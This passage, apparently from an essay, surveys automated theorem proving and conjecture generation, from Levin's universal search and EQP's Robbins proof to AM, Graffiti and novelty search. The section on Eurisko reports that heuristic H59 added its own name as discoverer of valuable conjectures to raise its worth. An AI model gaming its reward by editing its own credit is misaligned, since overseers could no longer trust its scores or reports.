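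Gödel thought this was quite possible, because he knew of other finite problems with equally large shortcuts. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* describes the letter, which came to light around 1989, as arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP question. That question asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists have long expected the answer to be no.

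Even a negative answer to Gödel's question would not establish that provers have to plan, because φ(n) measures the hardest formula of each length, and the theorems that interest mathematicians may be much easier. A positive answer would make proofs easy to find, but open-ended discovery would still require someone to choose which questions to give the machine.

Leonid Levin found a way to exploit the best method without knowing what it is. His 1973 paper on universal search states the result, and a blog post, *Universal Search* (2003), describes a simple version. Make a list of all possible programs. Give the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and stop when one of them outputs a correct answer. In the case of proofs, a correct answer is anything that the proof checker accepts. In another version, which Hutter reviews, a program's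 share of the time depends on its length. The total time is then at most

2^ℓ(p) × (time that p takes to find the proof + time to check it)

for any program p that finds a proof, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

The factor 2^ℓ(p) does not depend on the theorem. As theorems get harder, universal search falls behind any given program by no more than a fixed multiple. But the multiple is about 10^30 for a program of only 100 bits, and each further bit doubles it. Hutter's own algorithm gets the multiple down to 5, for programs that provably solve the problem within a time bound that is quick to compute. It does so by first searching through proofs that programs are correct, which adds a fixed cost that grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs. (Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, also relies on enumerating programs.)

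Levin's universal search uses no plan and no knowledge of mathematics, yet it is within a constant factor of optimal. This does not show that planning is unnecessary, because the programs it searches include every planner that anyone could write, and the one that finds the proof may be a planner. The result shows that a blind process can find a good prover given enough time, but it does not show how that prover works.

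In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his teacher, Andrey Kolmogorov, was unimpressed by this kind of optimality, which he considered too abstract. Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He admits that this is partly a feeling and that he doesn't know what the guessing algorithm is. The proof also drew on centuries of work by other people, so not all of the efficiency has to be in one brain.

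### Why short proofs need lemmas

Levin and Gödel asked how long it takes to find a proof. Two other results concern how long the proof itself has to be, and they show much more precisely how important lemmas and concepts are.

The older result is Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936. First-order arithmetic has variables only for whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that moving to the next order shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount. That is, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a k-step proof in the higher system, while its shortest proof in the lower system takes more than f(k) steps.

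Buss writes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never published a proof of his claim about proof length, which he measured in steps. Other logicians proved a version that counts symbols instead, and Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the original claim in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

A prover that works in too weak a system can therefore fail, however well it searches, on a theorem that has a short proof in a stronger system. This is a reason to want stronger concepts but not necessarily plans, because a program can list the stronger system's proofs just as blindly. It's also unclear how much ordinary theorems would gain. One standard argument for the version that counts symbols uses statements constructed for the purpose, which assert that a system has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length.

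The second result concerns lemmas directly. The rule that permits them, which logicians call "cut", lets us conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B that assumes A. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" applied to individual objects, can do without this rule. His procedure, cut elimination, mechanically turns any proof with lemmas into one without them.

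The resulting proof can be enormously long because it has to repeat a lemma's argument wherever the original used the lemma, and the copies multiply when lemmas rest on other lemmas. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, proves that the length of some proofs grows to a stack of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)). The height of the stack is within a constant of the depth of the formulas in the original proof, which is the number of layers of logical operations they contain. A stack of four 2s equals 65,536, and a stack of five has almost 20,000 digits.

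In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos concluded that sustained ordinary reasoning is impossible in a system without cut, because one cannot use conclusions already established. The mailing-list post *Explosion and Cut Required* quotes the passage.

The designer of a prover must therefore choose whether to allow lemmas. A proof without lemmas uses only pieces of the theorem itself, so a program that works backward from the theorem has few kinds of step to consider, but the proof may be too long to write down. A proof with lemmas may be short, but any formula could be a lemma. For hard theorems, then, a prover needs some source of intermediate statements. That source could be a planner that works out which statements would help, a person, or a program that derives many consequences and keeps them in case they are useful later.

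### Working backward from the theorem

The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1956, worked backward. Its subject was propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and its targets came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. People gave the program some axioms and a theorem to prove. It then worked roughly as follows:

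1. Look for an axiom or an earlier theorem that turns into the target when one substitutes other expressions for its variables.
2. If there is none, look for a known theorem of the form "if A, then the target", and make A a new target.
3. If the target has the form "if A, then C", look for a known theorem "if A, then B", and make "if B, then C" a new target.
4. Repeat this on the new targets until one of them matches something known, or until time or memory runs out.

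One of the first theorems in *Principia* is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". An axiom states "if p or p, then p". Substituting not-p for p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". The book defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p". The first step of the method is therefore enough to finish the proof.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Principia Mathematica. Newell, Shaw, and Simon then developed the idea of reasoning backward from the goal into means-ends analysis, the basis of their General Problem Solver. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation can't be applied yet, meeting its conditions becomes a subgoal.

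Means-ends analysis handles the earlier example of rewriting x² + 6x + 5 as a square plus a constant. The operation that produces a square needs x² + 6x + 9, but the expression has a 5 instead of a 9. Getting a 9 becomes the subgoal, which is achieved by adding and subtracting 9, the step that the myopic agent would not take.

Both programs were goal-directed, and their subgoals amounted to a simple kind of planning, since each specified what another part of the solution had to achieve. The search was directed at a goal at run time, but people chose that goal, and it concerned only formulas. The horizon was short because most of the Logic Theorist's proofs took only a few steps.

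A more mechanical program soon did better on the same book. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed a version of Gentzen's logic without lemmas, in which fixed rules break a formula into smaller pieces. The program proved more than 200 of the propositional theorems in *Principia* within minutes. It also worked backward, but it couldn't judge which steps looked promising. It didn't need to, because breaking down a formula in propositional logic always ends after finitely many steps. In first-order logic the process may never end, since a variable can stand for infinitely many expressions.

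### Working forward by a local preference

In 1965 Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a rule of inference that suits computers better than the many rules people use. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, explains it along with its later refinements. The program assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. It writes everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. When one clause contains A and another contains not-A, the program deletes both and joins whatever is left. For example, suppose that it has to prove that 12 is even and starts with these clauses:

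- x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
- 12 is a multiple of 4.
- 12 is not even (the denial of the theorem).

With x = 12, the first two clauses give "12 is even", which contradicts the denial. The program finds x = 12 without guessing, by unification, a procedure that finds the most general substitution that makes two expressions match.

Resolution, with one small additional rule, is complete, meaning that if the theorem follows from the axioms, some series of steps will reach a contradiction. A program that tries every possible step will eventually find that contradiction, the same guarantee as listing every proof. Provers that work with equations use a similar rule, paramodulation, which replaces part of one equation with an expression that another equation shows is equal.

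A complete set of rules still leaves open which step to try first. Otter, a prover from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, decided this with a procedure known as the given-clause loop. It keeps one collection of clauses that it has already used and another of clauses that are waiting. In outline, it does the following:

1. Pick a waiting clause, usually the shortest. This is the "given" clause.
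2. Derive everything that follows in one step from the given clause and the used ones.
3. Simplify each new clause with the equations already found, and discard it if it is too long or is only a special case of something known.
4. If a new clause completes a contradiction, stop. Otherwise, add the new clauses to the waiting collection, move the given clause to the used ones, and start again.

The preference for short clauses is a rule of thumb. Short clauses are often more general, and they keep the search from filling up with enormous formulas. But a clause's length does not measure how close it is to the theorem. A search that always took the shortest clause could also never reach a slightly longer one, so these provers sometimes take the clause that has been in the queue longest.

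The loop chooses each clause by an immediate feature, as a myopic agent does, but it keeps the clauses it passes over and can return to one days later. A bad choice therefore only wastes time, so in Demski's terms the loop works more by selection than by control.

Every clause the loop keeps is a lemma that all later steps can use, which avoids some of the repetition in proofs without lemmas. But the clauses can use only the vocabulary of the original problem, and the lemmas that shorten proofs most can be far more complex than any single clause.

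### The Robbins problem

The best test of this kind of search was a problem from 1933. Edward Huntington had shown that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". With x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", they are

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Shortly afterward Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could take the place of the third:

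n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies the Robbins equation. The hard part was to prove that anything satisfying it and the first two equations is a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof. Alfred Tarski, a leading logician, also worked on the problem. A 1996 mailing-list post, *breakthrough in AI*, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that he gave the problem to students and visitors and put it in a book.

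People at Argonne prepared for the solution over many years. According to McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996), Steve Winker heard of the problem in 1979, and Argonne researcher Larry Wos suggested that Winker look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker's paper *Robbins algebra* explains why they took this approach. Submitting the problem directly to Otter produced a large number of clauses but left the problem open. The conjecture might also have been false, and any counterexample would have to be infinite.

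Argonne's provers easily showed that some conditions suffice, such as x + x = x for every x. In the early 1980s Winker used insights from the provers' searches to prove by hand that much weaker conditions also suffice. It is enough that some C and D satisfy C + D = C, or even just n(C + D) = n(C).

In effect, Winker worked backward from the goal, as the Logic Theorist did. His lemmas also made the goal easier to reach, because proving Huntington's equation requires deriving one particular formula, while his second condition can be met with any suitable pair of expressions C and D.

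William McCune, also at Argonne, then wrote EQP (equational prover), which handles only equations. McCune (1997) describes it in *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* as not really meant for wide use, though good at problems about lattices, a family of structures that includes Boolean algebras. While the Robbins problem was still open, he compared search strategies on other equational theorems, mostly about structures resembling lattices and groups. McCune (1997) reports those experiments in *33 Basic Test Problems*, along with EQP's proofs of two already known Robbins lemmas.

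For the successful run, McCune gave EQP the Robbins equation and the denial of Winker's second condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y. He used these settings:

| Setting | What it did |
|---|---|
| Built-in associativity and commutativity | Treated sums that differ only in order or brackets as the same |
| "Super-0" restriction | Ignored most of the ways to match two sums |
| Basic paramodulation | Skipped replacements that an earlier step could have made |
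| Maximum weight of 70 | Discarded equations with more than 70 symbols |
| Pair algorithm with ratio 1 | Chose two equations at a time to combine, alternating between the shortest pair and the oldest |

Hurd gives an example in which two sums, one of three terms and one of four, can be matched in 1,044,569 ways. The restriction on matching reduces this to 139. With the restriction, EQP can in theory miss a proof that exists, so McCune gave up completeness for speed.

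The search started on October 2, 1996, and reached a contradiction on October 10, after about eight days on one processor of an IBM RS/6000 workstation. It used about 30 megabytes of memory. The proof has 15 steps, according to a summary by the US Department of Energy. EQP could not write a proof detailed enough for a separate checker, so McCune used its result to guide Otter to a more detailed proof, which a very simple program then checked.

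The purely mathematical goal had almost no influence on EQP's search during the eight days. EQP compared new equations with the denied condition only to check whether it could stop, and it chose which equations to combine by their length and age. Changing the target would have meant editing a line of the input file, and EQP would have chosen pairs by the same rule. It did not plan, because it never represented a step before taking it.

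McCune, on the other hand, was clearly pursuing a goal, and he, not the program, responded to obstacles. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's warning that the solution was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, studying the output and adjusting the settings to try to get what he called a well-behaved search, and several of the searches succeeded.

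It's less clear how much the search depended on Winker's lemmas. McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* lists a direct proof of Huntington's equation, from another EQP search that also reached Winker's first condition. EQP could therefore have solved the problem without any human lemma. Winker's conditions may still have made the proof easier to find, and they gave people at Argonne something to test their provers on while the main problem remained open.

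EQP's proof is good evidence that a theorem can defeat able mathematicians for 63 years and still not require a planner to prove it. EQP found the proof in eight days by choosing short and old equations, after Tarski had failed to find one. The people who designed and tuned the search were aiming at the result, but none of them knew the proof or told the program which direction to search in.

### Why the method did not spread

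The Robbins problem was a real open problem, but unusual. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications, concerning the size of axiom systems, and no known practical ones. The 1996 mailing-list post described the problem as on the fringe between mathematics and logic.

People also learned little from the proof at first. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every proof known by 2000 was based on EQP's. Kauffman's *The Robbins problem* (2001) then developed a new notation that let people fill in and understand the computer's argument. If Thurston is right that mathematicians produce understanding, much of the mathematics in this case came after the search.

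Similar methods kept producing results in the same area. In a discussion among Lean users, Roberts and Le Floch (2025) recall later work on very short axioms for Boolean algebra. For instance, if an operation is commutative, the single equation (p•q)•(p•(q•r)) = p is enough to define a Boolean algebra. But no comparable search settled a central problem of number theory or geometry in this period.

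The Robbins problem needs only three equations, whereas a number theorist draws on thousands of definitions and theorems, each of which adds possible steps. Increasing the choices per step from 10 to 1,000 increases the number of 15-step paths from 10^15 to 10^45. Wiles's proof was also much longer than 15 steps.

Length is a poor guide to a formula's usefulness outside problems like this one. Among equations in + and n, short equations are usually simple, and simple equations tend to be useful. In most of mathematics, the length of a statement depends on which definitions people have made. "Every elliptic curve is modular" has five words, but writing it out in terms of sets would take many pages. A program that prioritized short formulas would discard the long version, and nothing would lead it to invent the concept that makes the short version possible.

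EQP could not introduce new concepts, only rearrange and combine the symbols in the Robbins equation, which happened to be enough for that problem. Other proofs often need an object that does not appear in the statement, such as the elliptic curve that Frey built from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proofs by induction have a similar difficulty, because proving something for every whole number often requires proving a stronger statement first. A person or program has to pick that statement from infinitely many candidates, and the original may give little indication of which to choose.

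The last reason is that EQP did not learn from failed runs. It started each new run with the same preferences unless McCune changed them. He based each change on his experience with earlier output, and he could make only a limited number because a single run could take a week. The learned provers that appeared from 2017 onward took over part of this work by adjusting their own preferences after each batch of attempts.

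## Programs that generate conjectures, 1976 to 2026

EQP started from a statement that people had chosen. Other programs generate their own statements, and some also invent the concepts in them. No checker can determine whether a statement matters, so the people who built these programs had to write their own rules for what counts as interesting.

### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat's Stanford dissertation, *AM* (1976), describes a program, also called AM, that began with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists, equality and union. Lenat meant them to resemble what a four-year-old knows, so they did not include numbers or proof. Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on, and most started out empty. AM used about 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, to fill in blanks and to decide when to create a new concept and what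 to try next.

AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "check the examples of primes", along with the reasons its rules had given for each. It repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority, which often added new tasks to the agenda. The priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the rating of one reason, and A, F and C are the worths of the action, the blank and the concept, all on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The first factor could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task of checking the examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which make the first factor 0.648. A, F and C are 100, 700 and 800, which make the second factor 630, so the priority is 408. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess that worked well enough to leave unchanged.

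The formula doesn't refer to any theorem or concept that AM was supposed to reach. Lenat writes that the program could never succeed or fail in any absolute sense, and that its only aim was to spend its time on highly rated tasks. It was close to myopic, because it chose each task by its current rating and never represented the tasks that might follow. It could still get around small obstacles. For example, when it failed to find examples of union because it had no examples of sets, it added finding some sets to its agenda.

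Lenat's program AM reached numbers through a series of steps. It compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two equal pairs. Under one of its rules, a relation that rarely holds may be too strict, so AM weakened equality and got, among other things, "has the same size as". Another rule then replaced each list with a standard list of the same size, made of identical T's. Lenat renamed these lists "Numbers".

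AM derived addition by applying its old operations to the new objects, and it arrived at multiplication in four different ways, which raised multiplication's worth. It derived divisors by reversing multiplication. It then grouped numbers by how many divisors they have and found that only 1 has one divisor, while many numbers, the primes, have exactly two. It conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742.

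A typical run of AM lasted about 200 tasks and an hour of computing time, and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were worthless. AM could not prove anything, and Lenat reports that it found no mathematics new to the world purely on its own. It came closest with numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat at first thought these numbers were a waste of time, but then worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

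Lenat also tested how much AM depended on its scores. When he gave every initial concept the same starting worth, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. When he equalized the starting worths and had AM choose at random from the whole agenda, typically about 500 tasks, it slowed at least a hundredfold. Without the concept of equality, AM did not discover numbers. AM therefore needed only roughly accurate scores, but its discoveries depended on having the right initial concepts.

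AM stalled after building a few levels of concepts on top of those it started with. Its heuristics were mostly about sets and operations, and as its concepts moved further from those, it had to rely on heuristics too general to be of much use. For example, it defined exponentiation, found nothing about it and dropped it. Lenat concluded that AM needed to invent new heuristics, which was difficult because heuristics mostly come from hindsight. He also suggested letting it set small goals and reorder its tasks to serve them.

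### How much of AM's success was Lenat's?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research. They argued that its performance was impressive but its techniques were too obscure for anyone to build on. Lenat agreed with the general point and admitted that his account of the rules had been sloppy in places. He had listed separately some rules that he had coded together, so AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very large. But he maintained that the agenda worked as he had described.

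Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* emphasized how AM represented concepts in explaining its success. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. For example, one operation turned any function f(x, y) into f(x, x), which changes addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

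Haase partly rebuilt AM and, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), examined its step from lists to numbers. He found that the rule responsible worked only once, because it could not be applied to the kind of object it produced. He also argued that AM had only found a special kind of list, and that Lenat supplied the rest of the meaning when he named it "Numbers".

In his summary, Lenat writes that AM received no help from the user, but his log of its best run records three occasions when the user supplied an algorithm, for square roots, factoring and divisors.

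The most important human contribution to AM came before the program ran. Lenat explains that heuristics can be found by working backward from known discoveries. Primes, for instance, suggest the heuristic "look at the cases where a function takes an extreme value", since a prime has as few divisors as a number above 1 can have. He acknowledges that AM's heuristics and starting concepts in some sense encode its discoveries. AM looked only one task ahead, but its heuristics came from someone who already knew which ideas had led to discoveries in mathematics, much as a value function reflects the results of earlier games.

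We can't tell how far a similar program could go in areas where nobody knows the answers, because few people followed up on AM. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for that reason. According to a University of Edinburgh paper, AM's behavior was difficult to replicate or extend.

### Eurisko and the rule that credited itself

Lenat wrote his next program, Eurisko, to supply the new heuristics that AM had lacked. *EURISKO* describes each heuristic as a record with many small parts, so that heuristics could examine and change one another. Lenat started the program on the same elementary set theory as AM. In about 500 hours of computing, it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 heuristics. One was that if an inverse function will be used even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute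 it. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

Changing a heuristic seldom worked as well as changing a mathematical function. In one case, Eurisko tried to generalize a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when it might apply. The new version passed the test more often but was useful in no more situations than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules against similar changes.

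One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, quickly earned nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually had to put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not modify it. H59 did this without planning, because Eurisko selected heuristics by rewarding them for the discoveries credited to them, and the heuristics could edit the credits. A system that does not plan can therefore still undermine its own scoring if it can change the score.

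Eurisko had its best-known success outside mathematics, when it won a 1981 tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of computing time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

In the mid-1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, began writing Graffiti, a program that made conjectures mainly about graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines. Graffiti stored example graphs and a list of invariants, which are numbers one can calculate for any graph. It proposed inequalities between invariants and rejected any that failed for one of its examples. That left far too many, so Fajtlowicz added what he called the Dalmatian rule, which keeps an inequality only if it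 gives a tighter bound for at least one example than all the inequalities already kept.

For example, take a star, with one central point joined to four outer points. Its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined, is 4. Suppose the star is the only example and the program has already kept this inequality:

independence number ≥ average distance

Four pairs of points in the star are one step apart and six pairs are two steps apart, so the average distance is 1.6. Now the program considers another inequality:

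independence number ≥ radius

The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others. The star has radius 1. The new inequality is true but weaker than the old one, so the program discards it.

A hexagon has independence number 3, average distance 1.8 and radius 3. If it is added to the examples, the inequality that the program discarded gives the exact answer for it, while the old one gives only 1.8, so the program now keeps the discarded inequality. If the program also drops any inequality that is no longer strictly better than all the others on at least one example, it can never hold more inequalities than examples.

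The rule is entirely short-sighted because it only compares a candidate with what the program has now, regardless of whether a proof would be difficult or useful. It can still select good mathematics, and both inequalities in this example hold for every connected graph. Fan Chung proved the first, a Graffiti conjecture, in 1988. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) also cites a 1991 paper in which Odile Favaron, Maryvonne Mahéo and Jean-François Saclé proved another Graffiti conjecture, that the independence number is at least the residue, a number calculated from how many lines meet at each point.

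Fajtlowicz circulated hundreds of Graffiti's conjectures in a list called *Written on the Wall*. Mathematicians proved some and refuted many others, though there is no reliable total for either. A refutation was useful because the counterexample could be added to the program's examples. Fajtlowicz decided which conjectures to publish, and readers decided which to work on.

### Concepts and constants

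Simon Colton wrote HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, at Edinburgh in the late 1990s. Like AM, it built new concepts from old ones. It did this with a small set of general operations and ranked the results by measures such as novelty and simplicity. When two concepts had the same examples, it conjectured that they were equivalent. Unlike AM, HR had a way to check conjectures. In algebra, it could pass one to the theorem prover Otter for a proof and to another program for a counterexample.

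One of HR's concepts was a number whose count of divisors is itself one of the divisors, such as 9, which has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Colton called these refactorable numbers, and later found that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. To prove this, let n be an odd refactorable number. All its divisors are odd, and the count of divisors is one of them, so the count is odd. Divisors come in pairs, d and n/d, so the count is odd only if some divisor is paired with itself, which makes n a square. HR's scores brought the concept to Colton's attention, and he decided that it was worth studying.

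The Ramanujan Machine, which a team led by Ido Kaminer at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, searched for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its results was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

One version of the search calculated many simple expressions containing the constant and many continued fractions (nested fractions like the one above). It looked for expressions and fractions that agreed to a few digits, then recalculated those matches with much greater precision. A match to dozens of digits is strong evidence that the two are equal, but not a proof. People proved several of the formulas soon after their release, while others, including some for less well understood constants, remained unproved when the paper appeared. The number theorist Frank Calegari objected that the early examples were already known or followed easily from classical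 results.

The search selected formulas only for simplicity and a close numerical match, so it produced a list of separate facts without connecting them. In *From Euler to AI* (2025), members of the same group used language models to collect formulas for π from 455,050 papers. They confirmed 385 distinct formulas and, with a separate algorithm, proved relations between 360 of them. Of the formulas, 166 could be derived from a single mathematical object. People chose π and decided that its formulas were worth unifying.

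### From tables of graphs to language models

Randy Davila's TxGraffiti updated Fajtlowicz's approach. According to *The Optimist* (2024), the program starts with a table of graphs and their invariants. For a chosen invariant, it uses linear optimization to find the upper and lower bounds that fit the table most closely. It then ranks the bounds by touch number, the number of graphs in the table for which the two sides are equal. Finally, it removes any conjecture that follows from chaining others together.

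One TxGraffiti conjecture was that in a regular graph, where the same number of lines, r, meet at every point, the independence number is at most the matching number. The independence number is the largest number of points with no two joined by a line, and the matching number is the largest number of lines with no endpoint in common. Both are 3 for a hexagon, so it counts toward the touch number, the number of graphs for which the two are equal. Yair Caro, Davila and Ryan Pepper proved the conjecture. Any j points in an independent set have rj lines in total, and each neighboring point can receive at most r of them, so the j points have at least j neighbors. By Hall's marriage theorem, from 1935, every point in the set can then be paired with a neighbor of its own, which gives a matching as large as the set. The proof uses only textbook tools, so the program contributed by pointing out a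 simple relationship that people could easily have missed.

Davila (2024) says in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* that the program's conjectures have led to publications in respectable journals, and *The Optimist* cites six papers. This evidence doesn't show how many conjectures people read and ignored.

LeanConjecturer, a 2025 system, used a language model to write new statements in Lean, starting from 40 files of Lean's mathematical library. Of its 12,289 conjectures, 3,776 were well formed, new and too hard for one of Lean's standard automatic tactics. Its developers used them mainly as training problems for a prover. Here "interesting" meant little more than "not immediately provable", which is a sensible standard for training problems but weak evidence that a mathematician would care.

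### A correlation that led to theorems

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on a different method. When the mathematicians suspected that two kinds of data were related, the team trained a neural network to predict one from the other. If the network did much better than chance, they measured which inputs its predictions depended on most. The network was trained to predict accurately, and the mathematicians had to formulate a conjecture from the results themselves.

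András Juhász and Marc Lackenby applied this to knots, closed loops in three-dimensional space. One way to study a knot is algebraic and gives an integer called the signature, σ. Another is to measure the geometry of the space around the knot, including its volume. The network predicted the signature from the geometric measurements, and its predictions depended mostly on three of them. Juhász and Lackenby combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that

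|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. They then found counterexamples, and proved a weaker statement instead:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / inj³

Here inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space has a very thin part. The project produced one refuted conjecture and one theorem about knots.

Geordie Williamson used the same method in representation theory, which studies symmetry through matrices. Mathematicians had conjectured for about forty years that certain polynomials, each belonging to a pair of permutations, depend only on the shape of a graph that connects the pair. The graphs were too large for people to see a pattern. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs, and its predictions relied heavily on a particular kind of edge. Williamson and the DeepMind team used this finding to prove a theorem about how to take the graphs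 apart and calculate the polynomials. They also proposed a stronger statement that, if true, would prove the old conjecture, and checked it on about three million cases.

### Who did the filtering

None of these programs needed a distant goal to produce true and sometimes new statements. AM looked one task ahead, Graffiti compared inequalities with its current examples, and the Ramanujan Machine matched digits. This is good evidence that finding statements does not require long-range planning, but weaker evidence about finding worthwhile ones, because we mostly know about the conjectures that people selected. Lenat's estimate that his own program, AM, produced 25 winners and 60 worthless concepts is one of the few counts that include failures.

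Filtering conjectures may not require planning, even when people do it. The Dalmatian rule replaced part of Fajtlowicz's judgment with a comparison that any computer can make, and a mathematician who picks a surprising inequality from a list may not be planning much further ahead. Some of the filtering that people still do could be just as mechanical, and people can now ask language models to rank conjectures.

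The follow-up looks harder to replace with a rule. After their first conjecture failed, Juhász and Lackenby still aimed to relate a knot's signature to its geometry, so they worked out what had gone wrong and changed the statement until they could prove it. This work was goal-directed, and no rule in Graffiti or TxGraffiti does anything similar, since those programs discard a refuted inequality and search for another that fits the examples.

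People also supplied most of the concepts that these programs used. Graffiti and TxGraffiti could relate only invariants that someone had already defined, and the network in the knot project took as input measurements that geometers had spent decades developing. AM and HR created concepts, but only by applying a fixed set of operations, and AM stopped making progress when its rules no longer suited the concepts it had created.

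## Search without a distant objective, 2008 to 2026

The conjecture programs had no target theorem. In 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley began to argue that aiming for a distant target can make a search worse, even when the target is what one wants. They worked on evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidates, score the results and breed from the best.

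The score usually measures how close a candidate is to the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, object that the stepping stones to an objective often don't resemble it. Someone caught in a Chinese finger trap, for example, has to push their fingers together before they can pull them apart, which looks like a step backward. They call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to a solution, and argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the right stepping stones.

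### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for doing something new. Someone first has to decide how to describe a candidate's behavior in numbers and how to measure the distance between two behaviors. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Run each candidate and record its behavior.
2. Find the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k.
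3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behavior to the archive.
4. Breed the next candidates from the most novel ones.

The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already been. The objective is used only to stop the search if a candidate happens to reach it.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the algorithm scored each network by how close to the goal its robot finished. A second scored each network by how far its robot finished from where other robots had finished. A third selected networks at random. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

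| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations and goal-directed search took 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Later tests by other people had similar results. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48.

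### Is novelty enough?

Novelty search solved the maze without a distant objective. It does maximize a score, novelty, as Lehman and Stanley say themselves. But it judges each candidate immediately, by comparing it with what already exists, so its selection is myopic.

A more serious objection is that the success of novelty search depends on how people describe behavior. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behavior by where it finished, and the task was to finish in a certain place, so their description contained some knowledge of the task. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

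Novelty search can also fail when there are too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without getting better at navigating the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Mathematics is more like this open maze than the closed one, because a program can produce new truths forever by adding larger and larger numbers.

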